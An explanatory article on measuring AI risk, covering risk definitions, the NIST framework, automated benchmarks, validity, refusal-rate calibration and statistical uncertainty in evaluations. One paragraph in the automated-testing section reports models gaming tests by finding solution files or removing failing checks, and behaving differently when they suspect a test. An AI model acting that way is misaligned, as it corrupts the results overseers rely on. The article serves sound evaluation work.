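# Measuring AI risk: methods, uncertainty and comparison

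## What it means to measure an AI risk

Measuring an AI risk means gathering evidence about how likely an AI system is to contribute to harm and how bad that harm would be. AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators do this work both before and after a model is released. They give models automated tests, compare people who work with a model to people who work without one, and attack models to find out how they fail (red-teaming). They also ask experts to estimate probabilities and study records of systems in use. Companies and regulators use the results to decide whether a model should be released and what safeguards it needs. Most of the concepts are older than the field. The usual definition of risk comes from nuclear engineering, and much of the thinking about what a test score means comes from psychology.

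### Risk, hazard and harm

Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two engineers who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, set out a definition that risk analysts still use in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). To state a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? How bad would it be? Each answer to "what can happen" is a scenario, s. Attach to it a probability p and an amount of damage x, and the risk is the whole list of such triples:

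R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common practice of reducing this list to a single number, probability times damage. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both come to one expected death, yet few people would treat them as the same risk. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much. Because no analyst thinks of every scenario, they also allowed for an extra entry to cover whatever the list leaves out. That entry may be large for a general-purpose AI model, which millions of people put to uses its makers never planned. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk by combining probability and severity.

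A hazard is a property or capability that could lead to harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. Kaplan and Garrick gave the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowing boat and small in a liner.

Some language models can correctly answer virology questions, including questions about why an experiment keeps failing. This is a *capability* that students and vaccine researchers want. It is also a *hazard*, because the same answers could help someone produce a dangerous virus. *Exposure* is the extent to which the hazard meets conditions in which it can do damage. Here, it depends on how many people with bad intentions can reach the model, whether its refusals stop them, and whether they have a laboratory. The *harm* is people falling ill or dying.

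Some invented figures make the difference plain. Suppose that 1,000 people a year approach the model intending to cause an outbreak, that 1 in 10 of them gets past its refusals, and that 1 in 50 of those has a usable laboratory. That leaves two people a year. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of success with the model's help, and would have had a 1 in 200 chance with textbooks and a search engine. The model then adds

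1,000 × 1/10 × 1/50 × (1/100 − 1/200) = 0.01

outbreaks a year, or about one in a century. A virology test bears on only one figure in that line, the success rate with the model, and bears on it indirectly. Better safeguards would lower the 1 in 10 and leave the capability untouched, so two companies could offer the same model, with the same hazard, at very different levels of risk. And the 0.01 is still not a full statement of the risk, since it lumps together an outbreak that ends after three cases and one that spreads around the world.

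### Numbers, bands and descriptions

A calculation like that one is *quantitative*, meaning it gives likelihood and severity as numbers with units, such as outbreaks per year or deaths per outbreak. Anyone can check it, combine it with other numbers or prove it wrong. The danger is false precision, because a guess in the formula looks the same as a measurement.

*Semi-quantitative* methods sort risks into ordered bands. An assessor might rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, with a written definition for each level, and place every risk on a grid. This suits cases where experts can tell "rare" from "very rare" but could not defend a figure. However, doing arithmetic on the ratings can misrank risks. If each step up either scale stands for a tenfold increase, a risk rated 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity has about the same expected damage as one rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity,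 because the hundredfold drop in likelihood cancels the hundredfold rise in severity. Many organisations multiply the two ratings, which gives 9 for the first risk and 5 for the second. The rare catastrophe then gets a lower priority only because of how the levels were numbered.

*Qualitative* measurement describes which scenarios are possible, how they could come about, and what would have to go wrong along the way. It can be as rigorous as a calculation. If a virologist spends two days with a model and records one conversation in which it diagnoses a failed experiment that a trained technician could not explain, the record shows that this can happen, but not how often.

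### Validity and reliability

A model's ability to help a novice in a laboratory is a *construct*, something a measurement is supposed to capture but that nobody can observe directly. An evaluator has to measure something observable in its place, such as the share of 100 multiple-choice virology questions that the model gets right. *Construct validity* is how well this substitute captures the construct. The score could overstate the model's ability, since a model might have memorised textbook facts and still be useless to someone whose cell culture has died. It could also understate that ability if the model does badly at choosing among five options but is very good at talking a beginner through a procedure.

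*External validity* is how far a test result holds outside the test. Watching novices work in a real laboratory, instead of asking them questions, greatly improves construct validity. But the novices may be paid university students working for a few weeks with legal materials, while the person evaluators are worried about may have a year, strong motives and nobody to ask. Experiments also need *internal validity*, which means that the difference between two groups comes from the model and not from something else, such as one group having had more biology lessons.

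A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it under the same conditions gives about the same result. Evaluators cannot assume reliability, because language models vary their answers from run to run and human graders disagree. A highly reliable measurement can still be invalid. If the model scores 80 percent on the multiple-choice test every time, its consistent scores are no evidence that the test measures how well the model can help with laboratory work. Validity does require some reliability, because a score that varies widely between identical runs cannot track anything closely.

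### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the model answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly. Another 100 questions of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. This *sampling uncertainty* arises because evaluators observe only some items, runs or people. They can express it as a confidence interval, and here the 95 percent interval is roughly 72 to 88 percent. If evaluators repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they computed this way would contain the true rate. With 400 questions and the same percentage correct, the interval narrows to about 76 to 84 percent.

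*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, including doubt about the method itself. For example, evaluators may not know whether multiple-choice questions capture practical help, or whether a better prompt would have raised the model's score. Adding a million more questions of the same type would shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing without resolving either doubt. Strictly speaking, sampling uncertainty is also a lack of knowledge, but it is worth keeping separate because there is a formula for it, which makes it easy to report that part and forget the rest.

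In risk estimates, the uncertainty from sources other than measurement is often far larger. In the invented outbreak example, if we know only that between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5 would-be attackers have a laboratory, the model's contribution could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1 outbreaks a year. Measuring the model's virology score more exactly would not narrow that hundredfold range.

### What the NIST framework asks for

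The best-known official statement of what AI risk measurement should include is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement standards. The framework divides the work into four functions. GOVERN covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, MAP identifies the risks in a system's context, MEASURE assesses them, and MANAGE acts on the results. Kaplan and Garrick's three questions arise under MAP, before MEASURE. At that stage, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify, based on past uses, public incident reports and outside feedback. Under MEASURE, they gather better evidence, starting with the most significant risks. NIST says systems should be tested before deployment and regularly afterwards.

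MEASURE allows quantitative, qualitative or mixed methods. Mixing them helps because a scored test covers only the failures someone thought to test for, while open-ended investigation can find others. NIST also tells organisations to consider ways of tracking risks that have no adequate metric yet.

Test results should come with measures of uncertainty. Without them a reader cannot tell whether a model that scores 81 is more capable than one that scores 78, or whether a score just under a safety threshold is really under it. NIST's framework does not name a technique, but NIST publishes a Playbook of suggested actions. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), from the US advocacy group the Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists these actions, which include using confidence intervals, standard errors and bootstrapping (recomputing a result on many random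 resamples of the data). Another suggested action is to find ways of measuring construct, internal and external validity, so the Playbook also covers sources of uncertainty other than sampling.

NIST also asks for comparisons to "performance benchmarks". A score of 45 percent on a virology test is alarming if practising virologists score 20 percent, but not if first-year students score 60 percent. According to Winters and Fergusson, the Playbook's comparisons are with simpler or traditional models, human performance and other manual ways of doing the task.

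Organisations should document their results, along with their test sets, metrics and tools. NIST connects documentation with transparency, human review and accountability, and documentation also guards against selective reporting. Under MEASURE, organisations also record the risks they will not or cannot measure, and the Playbook adds to this record the metrics they considered but did not use. A reader who sees only the completed tests could easily take a missing result as reassuring.

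NIST's last request is for independent review, which it says can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. A company that wants to sell a model gains from a finding of low risk, and its engineers may overlook flaws in tests they designed. But the provision calls for independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, so a company can meet it without using any outside reviewers.

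MEASURE also covers checking whether the metrics themselves work, but it does not set a sample size, a confidence level or a maximum tolerable risk. A deployed system's remaining risk should stay within the organisation's tolerance, which the organisation sets itself. The framework is voluntary, and NIST says that its actions are not a checklist and that users may adopt only some of them. It is useful as a shared list of what a careful measurement contains, but complying with it is not evidence that a system is safe.

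NIST is now revising the framework. According to the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Within MEASURE, that instruction most obviously affects the provision on environmental impact and hardly affects those on uncertainty, comparison or documentation. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment, but version 1.0 remains the only finished text. The announcement's graphic still shows the same four functions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".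 According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The new title alone is therefore no sign that NIST has narrowed the framework to systems beyond human ability.

### Two meanings of "benchmark"

When NIST asks for comparison with "performance benchmarks", it means standards for judging a result, which is the older sense of the word. AI researchers usually use "benchmark" to mean a set of test questions with a scoring rule. The Playbook uses both senses. One action is to apply "public benchmarks", which are test sets, and another is to compare a system with "manual performance benchmarks", which are levels of human performance.

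The ambiguity matters because a developer can run a model on five benchmarks, in the researchers' sense, without comparing the results with anything. From here on, "benchmark" means only a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, except in quotations. A "reference point" is whatever a result is compared with, such as human performance, an earlier system, existing tools or a stated tolerance.

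The main kinds of evidence bear on different parts of a risk, as the virology model illustrates:

| Kind of evidence | Question it helps to answer | For the virology model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | What can the model do on set tasks? | How many virology questions does it get right? |
| Controlled experiments with people | How much does the model add to what people can do? | Do novices get further in the laboratory with it than with a search engine? |
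| Red-teaming and hazard analysis | What can go wrong, and by what route? | Can a determined user get past its refusals? |
| Expert estimates | How likely is something that nobody has yet observed? | What share of would-be attackers could obtain a laboratory? |
| Risk models | What overall likelihood and severity follow from the separate estimates? | How many outbreaks a year does the model add, and of what size? |
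| Records from systems in use | What has already happened, and how often? | How many users ask for dangerous help, and how many receive it? |

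## Automated tests of models: what the scores show

An automated test gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers without a person judging each one. In the simplest tests, the model picks from several options and code compares its choice with an answer key. Other tests require open-ended answers, such as a laboratory protocol or a reply to someone in distress, and a second model often grades them.

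Two official guides explain how to run such tests. The first is a NIST draft, AI 800-2, which covers everything from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result. NIST asked for comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST has not yet published a final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published the second guide, *Best Practice* (2026), in July. It builds on NIST's draft and covers in more detail how to get the best performance out of a model, but it leaves out how to interpret the results.

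### From a construct to a score

An evaluator first needs a purpose, because the purpose determines the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. Someone who wants to know whether a model makes a biological attack easier needs different questions from someone choosing a model for a hospital. The Network asks evaluators to define the construct precisely before they run anything, to state what it leaves out, and to measure its components separately. For example, a single score for "ability to help a novice in a virology laboratory" would mix at least two components, knowing virology and explaining it to a beginner.

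Most evaluators look for an existing benchmark. They should read some of its questions themselves and work out how the questions relate to the ability they want to measure. An evaluator who uses a multiple-choice virology test to estimate how much practical help a model can give needs evidence that the two are related, perhaps from specialists. If every model passes the test, or every model fails it, the results can't distinguish between them. It also helps if the questions vary, because a quirk shared by all of them could distort the whole score.

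A model's first score on a new test may be too low because the model misread the instructions, answered in a format that the grading code could not process, or refused to answer. *Capability elicitation* means trying to get a model's best performance, for instance by rewording prompts or giving it more time to reason. But it can also inflate the score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on a 100-question test, and the model has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly with any of them. The highest of the 20 scores will typically be about 69 percent, through luck alone.

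Evaluators should therefore tune on one set of questions and report results on another. The Network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the benchmark for tuning, and the other 20 to 30 percent for a final run. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning. A smaller final set makes the result less precise. Using 100 questions instead of all 400 doubles the width of the confidence interval. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

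A model's score also depends on how the test is run. Models that reason for longer generally score higher and cost more. Two companies that host the same model may get different answers from it because they allow it different amounts of text or store its internal numbers with different precision. Answers vary from run to run even at the setting that should remove randomness, so evaluators should ask the model each question several times.

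The most important setting for measuring risk is whether the model's safeguards are on. A test with the safeguards off measures what the model can do, which is the hazard, while a test with them on measures what a user could get from the model by asking in the same way. If evaluators do not report which setting they used, a low virology score could mean either that the model knows little or that it refused to answer.

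A model that grades open-ended answers needs a rubric setting out what an answer must contain to earn each grade. Evaluators write the rubric with specialists. Because the grading model still makes mistakes, people should also grade a representative sample of the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check on a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. The grading model agreed exactly with expert judgement on 77 percent of 30 sampled answers. Most disagreements arose where the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 59 to 88 percent.

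An agreement rate also does not show whether the grader is too lenient or too harsh. A random sample of human grades can be used to correct for this. Suppose the grading model passes 70 percent of 1,000 answers. Among 100 of those answers that people also graded, the model passes 72 and the people pass 64. The model's pass rate is 8 percentage points too high, so the corrected pass rate is 70 − 8 = 62 percent. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

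Finally, evaluators combine the grades into one number, and the rule they choose can change the result greatly. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its average score is 30 percent. If one success in ten attempts is enough (a rule researchers call pass@10), it scores 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. If it has to succeed on at least three attempts out of five, it scores 16 percent. The 97 percent figure is the relevant one for someone trying to break into a computer system, who can see at once whether an attempt worked. Someone growing a virus may lose weeks to every failure, so the average is more informative in that case.

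Even a carefully calculated score can be wrong for reasons that appear only in the transcripts. Models sometimes look up the answers online, find a solution file that someone left in the test environment, or remove the checks that their code fails. Each of these raises the score without any increase in ability. Some models also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. They may not mention this, so even a careful reading of the transcripts cannot rule it out.

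### Capability and reliability

An average score does not show how a model's failures are spread across tasks. Two AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser, might each succeed on 70 percent of their attempts at ten tasks. Agent A always completes the same seven tasks and fails the other three, while Agent B has a 70 percent chance of success on every attempt at any task. A company could give A the seven tasks and keep the other three for its staff, but it could not predict when B would fail. If the company needs five successes in a row on a task, A would achieve this on seven tasks and B on fewer than two on average, since 0.7⁵ is about 0.17.

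In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal of evaluation, alongside capability. They mean the reliability of the system, which is different from the reliability of a measurement. They divide it into four parts:

- *consistency*, whether the agent behaves the same way each time;
- *robustness*, whether it copes when conditions change;
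- *predictability*, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail;
- *safety*, how serious its failures are.

Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. The models often handled technical faults well but could fail when someone reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would get right. Between early 2024 and late 2025, new models became steadily more accurate, but their combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability hardly improved.

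The study used only a few benchmarks, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so the gap may be different now. Capability and reliability would still need separate scores, because they matter for different risks. A criminal may need a model to succeed only once, while a hospital that lets a model order drugs needs it to succeed almost every time. The hospital also needs to know how serious the model's errors are, since they could range from late forms to fatal doses. The Princeton researchers add that an agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to work alone.

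Reliability is harder to measure than accuracy. Running each task five times costs about five times as much as running it once, and mistakes in the answer key distort the results more. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some of the official answers were wrong, so agents that were confident and correct appeared overconfident. When the Princeton team used only verified tasks, almost every agent's predictability score improved.

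### What safety benchmarks cover

Safety benchmarks test how readily a model produces harmful output or takes harmful actions. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 170, or 81 percent, test only for known risks in predefined ways, for example with a fixed list of prompts that ask for hate speech. Another 33 test for new forms of known problems, often by generating variations on prompts automatically. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers understand well but safety testers usually overlook, such as a model doing worse on inputs unlike its training data. Only two test for failures that nobody had anticipated.

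Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since a fixed list of prompts can include only what its authors thought of. They could at least state what they left out, but they do so for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34 percent). Most benchmarks are also far simpler than real use. In 143 of them (68 percent), the model gets one message and gives one reply, whereas a real user can persist over several messages.

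Pass or fail rates are the main or only result in 166 of the benchmarks (79 percent). Such a rate counts a cruel joke and a working bomb recipe as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks grade the severity of harm, and only 14 of those justify their grades, using earlier research, industry standards or companies' usage policies. For the other 22, the grades come from the benchmark authors' own judgement or from a language model, or have no stated basis. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a typical safety benchmark covers what can happen in a list of familiar scenarios, but not how likely each is in real use or how bad it would be. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and advise treating their exact counts as indicative.

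### From refusal rates to exposure

The authors of a benchmark decide how many prompts of each kind to include, so its refusal rate does not show how often people would receive harmful answers in practice. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024. The prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries to chatbots. Haiku refused 80.6 percent of the benchmark's requests for sexual content, and such requests made up 5.93 percent of real queries. The result is

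(1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115

or about 1,150 answered requests per 100,000 queries.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Estimated answered requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

Haiku failed to refuse about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm. The estimated exposure is about a thousand times as high, mainly because requests for sexual content are more than a hundred times as common. (The table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content, which makes violence look like the larger exposure. That cannot be right, because the model would then be answering more violent requests than users made. The paper's appendix has the correct figures.)

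The formula leaves out severity, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. If answering a request about violence did ten times as much harm as answering one for sexual content, the two categories would pose about the same risk. The formula also leaves out repeated attempts. If someone rewords a self-harm request 50 times, and each version independently has a 2.2 percent chance of getting an answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.978⁵⁰, or about 67 percent. Not every answer is harmful, since a model can answer a question about self-harm carefully and supportively. WildChat's users may also differ from those of another service.

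In a second example, Yu and colleagues add severity by estimating what copyright violations might cost a small chatbot service in a year. They multiply five figures:

- a 0.6 percent failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo on copyright requests that use known tricks for getting past safeguards;
- a 1 percent share of queries that use such tricks;
- a 0.2 percent chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit;
- 3.65 million queries a year;
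- $31,591 in damages per case.

The product is about $14,000, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. They present it only as an illustration. The weakest figure is probably the 1 percent, which covers every query that uses these tricks because nobody knows how many of them concern copyright. The damages figure is also a problem because it is the average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the typical award, while the formula calls for the ordinary average. A few awards run into millions of dollars. If the awards roughly follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary average and the estimated cost are both more than ten times as high.

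Yu and colleagues' benchmark on teenagers' mental health also accounts for the number of users. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave substandard responses 12.5 percent of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59 percent and Claude's at 3 percent. The burden estimate is more useful to a regulator deciding where to look first, and the failure rate to a parent choosing a chatbot. The burden estimate also depends on an assumption about how often teenagers seek this kind of help, and it is not a count of young people harmed.

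### Contamination and blind tests

A model that saw the test questions during training may recall the answers instead of working them out. This is called *contamination*. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and would get 60 percent of the others right, it scores 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72 percent, although its real ability is 60 percent.

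On a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination makes the hazard look greater than it is. The more worrying error occurs on refusal tests, where contamination makes a model look safer than it is, because a model that has learned to refuse the benchmark's exact prompts may still answer similar ones. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of whether benchmarks measure what they are said to measure, includes preparing for contamination among its eight recommendations. The simplest precaution is to keep the questions or answers private.

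In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme built on this principle, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task. Developers can volunteer models, which NIST tests on data the developers have never seen. NIST scores every model on a task in the same way and plans to publish the results with measures of uncertainty.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks test useful skills, so the results so far provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark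 Performance* reports that NIST has warned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets.

Outsiders cannot check hidden questions for errors like those in τ-bench, or judge whether they measure what the test is meant to measure, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. Hiding the questions also does not stop developers from tuning their models to do well on a particular kind of test. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that NIST, in another draft from August 2026, warned that optimising a system for a benchmark may not show how well it will perform in the real world.

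### When automated tests are worth using

Automated tests cost less than experiments on people, and evaluators can repeat them whenever a model changes. If a company alters its safeguards, it can run the same 1,000 prompts before and after and see which answers change. Automated tests are strongest in comparisons like this, because a badly worded question or a slightly harsh grader affects both runs and some of the error cancels out. NIST considers automated benchmarks especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, though it says they cannot meet every evaluation goal.

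The Network warns that automation also favours whatever a machine can easily score, even when that is only a stand-in for what evaluators want to know. For example, counting refusals is much easier than finding out whether a conversation left a teenager worse off. The Network recommends that evaluators justify any use of automated grading, and that they use automated tests for screening, with regular human review.

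Moving from a score to a claim about risk is harder. If a model reveals dangerous information in a test, we know it can do so, provided the information is correct. A pass means only that the model did not fail on those prompts with those settings. This is useful evidence if the evaluators tried hard to elicit failures and the questions resemble real use, but it is weak support for calling a system safe. NIST says that people sometimes generalise evaluation results beyond the test setting without justification, and it lists how well pre-release tests predict post-release risks as an open research question.

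## How uncertain a test score is

A model that answers 140 of 200 virology questions correctly scores 70 percent, with some sampling uncertainty. Statisticians have long had formulas for calculating that uncertainty, but AI developers rarely used them and just printed the highest score in bold. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explained how to apply the formulas to language models and recommended treating and reporting evaluations as experiments. Much of the later work builds on that paper.

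### The standard error

Miller treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The true score is what the model would get on the whole pool. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score evaluators see and the true one. If each answer is simply right or wrong, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For 70 percent on 200 questions, that is √(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 64 to 76 percent.

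Because n is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions. An interval of plus or minus 1 point would take about 8,000 questions, which is rarely possible when specialists have to write each one.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that each question is a separate draw, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, or put the same problem in several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong. Survey statisticians multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by a *design effect*:

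1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. This correlation is 0 if answers from the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the model always gets a whole group right or wrong.

Suppose the 200 questions come in 20 groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, from 3.2 to 6.2 points. The interval is now plus or minus 12 points, or 58 to 82 percent. The 200 questions give about as much information as 54 independent ones.

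The effect of grouping varies across real tests. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10 percent on RACE-H, another reading test.

Miller's method estimates the correlation from the test results, which works badly when there are few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with a small mathematics model and problems made from templates (the same word problem with different names and numbers). With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the right value only about half the time. Resampling whole templates, a standard way to allow for grouping, raised this to 85 percent. But on a coding test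 where all 40 tasks came from a single software project, intervals from the same method never contained the right value, because there were no other projects to resample.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation from other results, such as those of earlier models on the same benchmark, and to widen the interval accordingly. This brought the share of intervals containing the right value back to between 93 and 98 percent. It did not work for pass@16, which requires only one success in 16 attempts. On the most concentrated test, the widened intervals still contained the right value only 76 percent of the time. Safety benchmarks that generate many variations on a few prompts have the same structure as Qiu's templates, so their developers should report the number of original prompts as well as the total.

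### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A test score can change if evaluators choose different questions or if the model answers the same questions differently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first source of variation data noise and the second prediction noise. Asking each question several times reduces only prediction noise.

How uncertain a test score is depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all the questions that might have been in the test. If a model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy has no sampling uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy still has plenty.

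The table shows the difference for a 200-question test whose questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always gets right.

| Answers per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |

After about ten answers per question, further repeats barely improve the estimate of generalized accuracy, and only more questions would improve it much. Miller points out that turning down the model's randomness setting is a poor substitute for repeats, because it changes the behaviour being tested and can make scores vary more from question to question.

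Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether an update changed a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Estimating risk nearly always requires generalized accuracy, since no attacker will ask exactly those 200 questions. Evaluators can mislead readers if they report one number without saying which accuracy they mean. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

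Keller and colleagues also propose a different way of estimating generalized accuracy, the *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them to the probability p of a correct answer:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. The method is called "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed unknowns and the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve.

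Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The estimated scores were close to the simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The method also showed patterns that averages hide. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of models averaged about 83 percent. On word problems about tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. When judging whether arguments were logically valid, they were less consistent on each question but varied less between questions, so repeated runs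 would help more on that task.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simplest version assumes that a question is equally difficult for every model once ability is taken into account. That fails if one developer's training data contained some of the answers, or if another developer removed dangerous biology from its training data. NIST says that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the results. Generalized accuracy itself assumes that the questions resemble a random draw from a wider set, which is harder to check because people usually chose them by hand.

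### Small tests and Bayesian intervals

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many of the most informative tests are too small for this to hold. Expert questions are expensive; for example, one set of 510 annotated contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

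The standard formula fails visibly at extreme scores. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the formula gives an interval from 85 to 105 percent. If it gets all 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. Intervals can also be too narrow in less obvious ways. In simulated tests of 100 questions, 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrapping, one of the techniques in NIST's Playbook, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

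For a single score on independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The centre of the 95 percent Wilson interval is the test score shifted towards 50 percent, about as far as adding two right and two wrong answers would shift it. The interval always stays between 0 and 100 percent. For 19 right answers out of 20, it runs from 76 to 99 percent, and for 20 out of 20, from 84 to 100 percent. For 140 out of 200, it runs from 63 to 76 percent, almost the same as the standard interval.

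The other replacement is Bayesian. Evaluators start with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what they believe before the test, and update it with the results. If they start by treating every success rate as equally likely, then after S right answers out of N the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). For 20 out of 20, the middle 95 percent of that distribution runs from 84 to 99.9 percent. This range is a *credible interval*, which means that, given the prior, the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying inside it. A confidence interval does not support that statement, though people often read it that way.

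Bayesian methods also extend more easily to complicated tests. When questions came in groups, a Bayesian model was the only method in the simulations whose intervals were reliable at every sample size. The comparison favoured the Bayesian model because the simulated success rates came from the distribution it used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with mismatched priors and found that the Bayesian intervals were generally still at least as reliable as the standard ones. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) applies the same approach to answers with several possible grades, and suggests collecting more answers until the interval is narrow enough.

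All these methods agree when a test has thousands of independent questions and the score is well away from 0 or 100. No fixed number of questions is enough for every test. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, studied 24 medical imaging tasks and found that reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending partly on the measure of performance. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they seek approval for medical devices that use AI. The same formulas apply to experiments with people, which usually have far fewer participants than a benchmark has questions.

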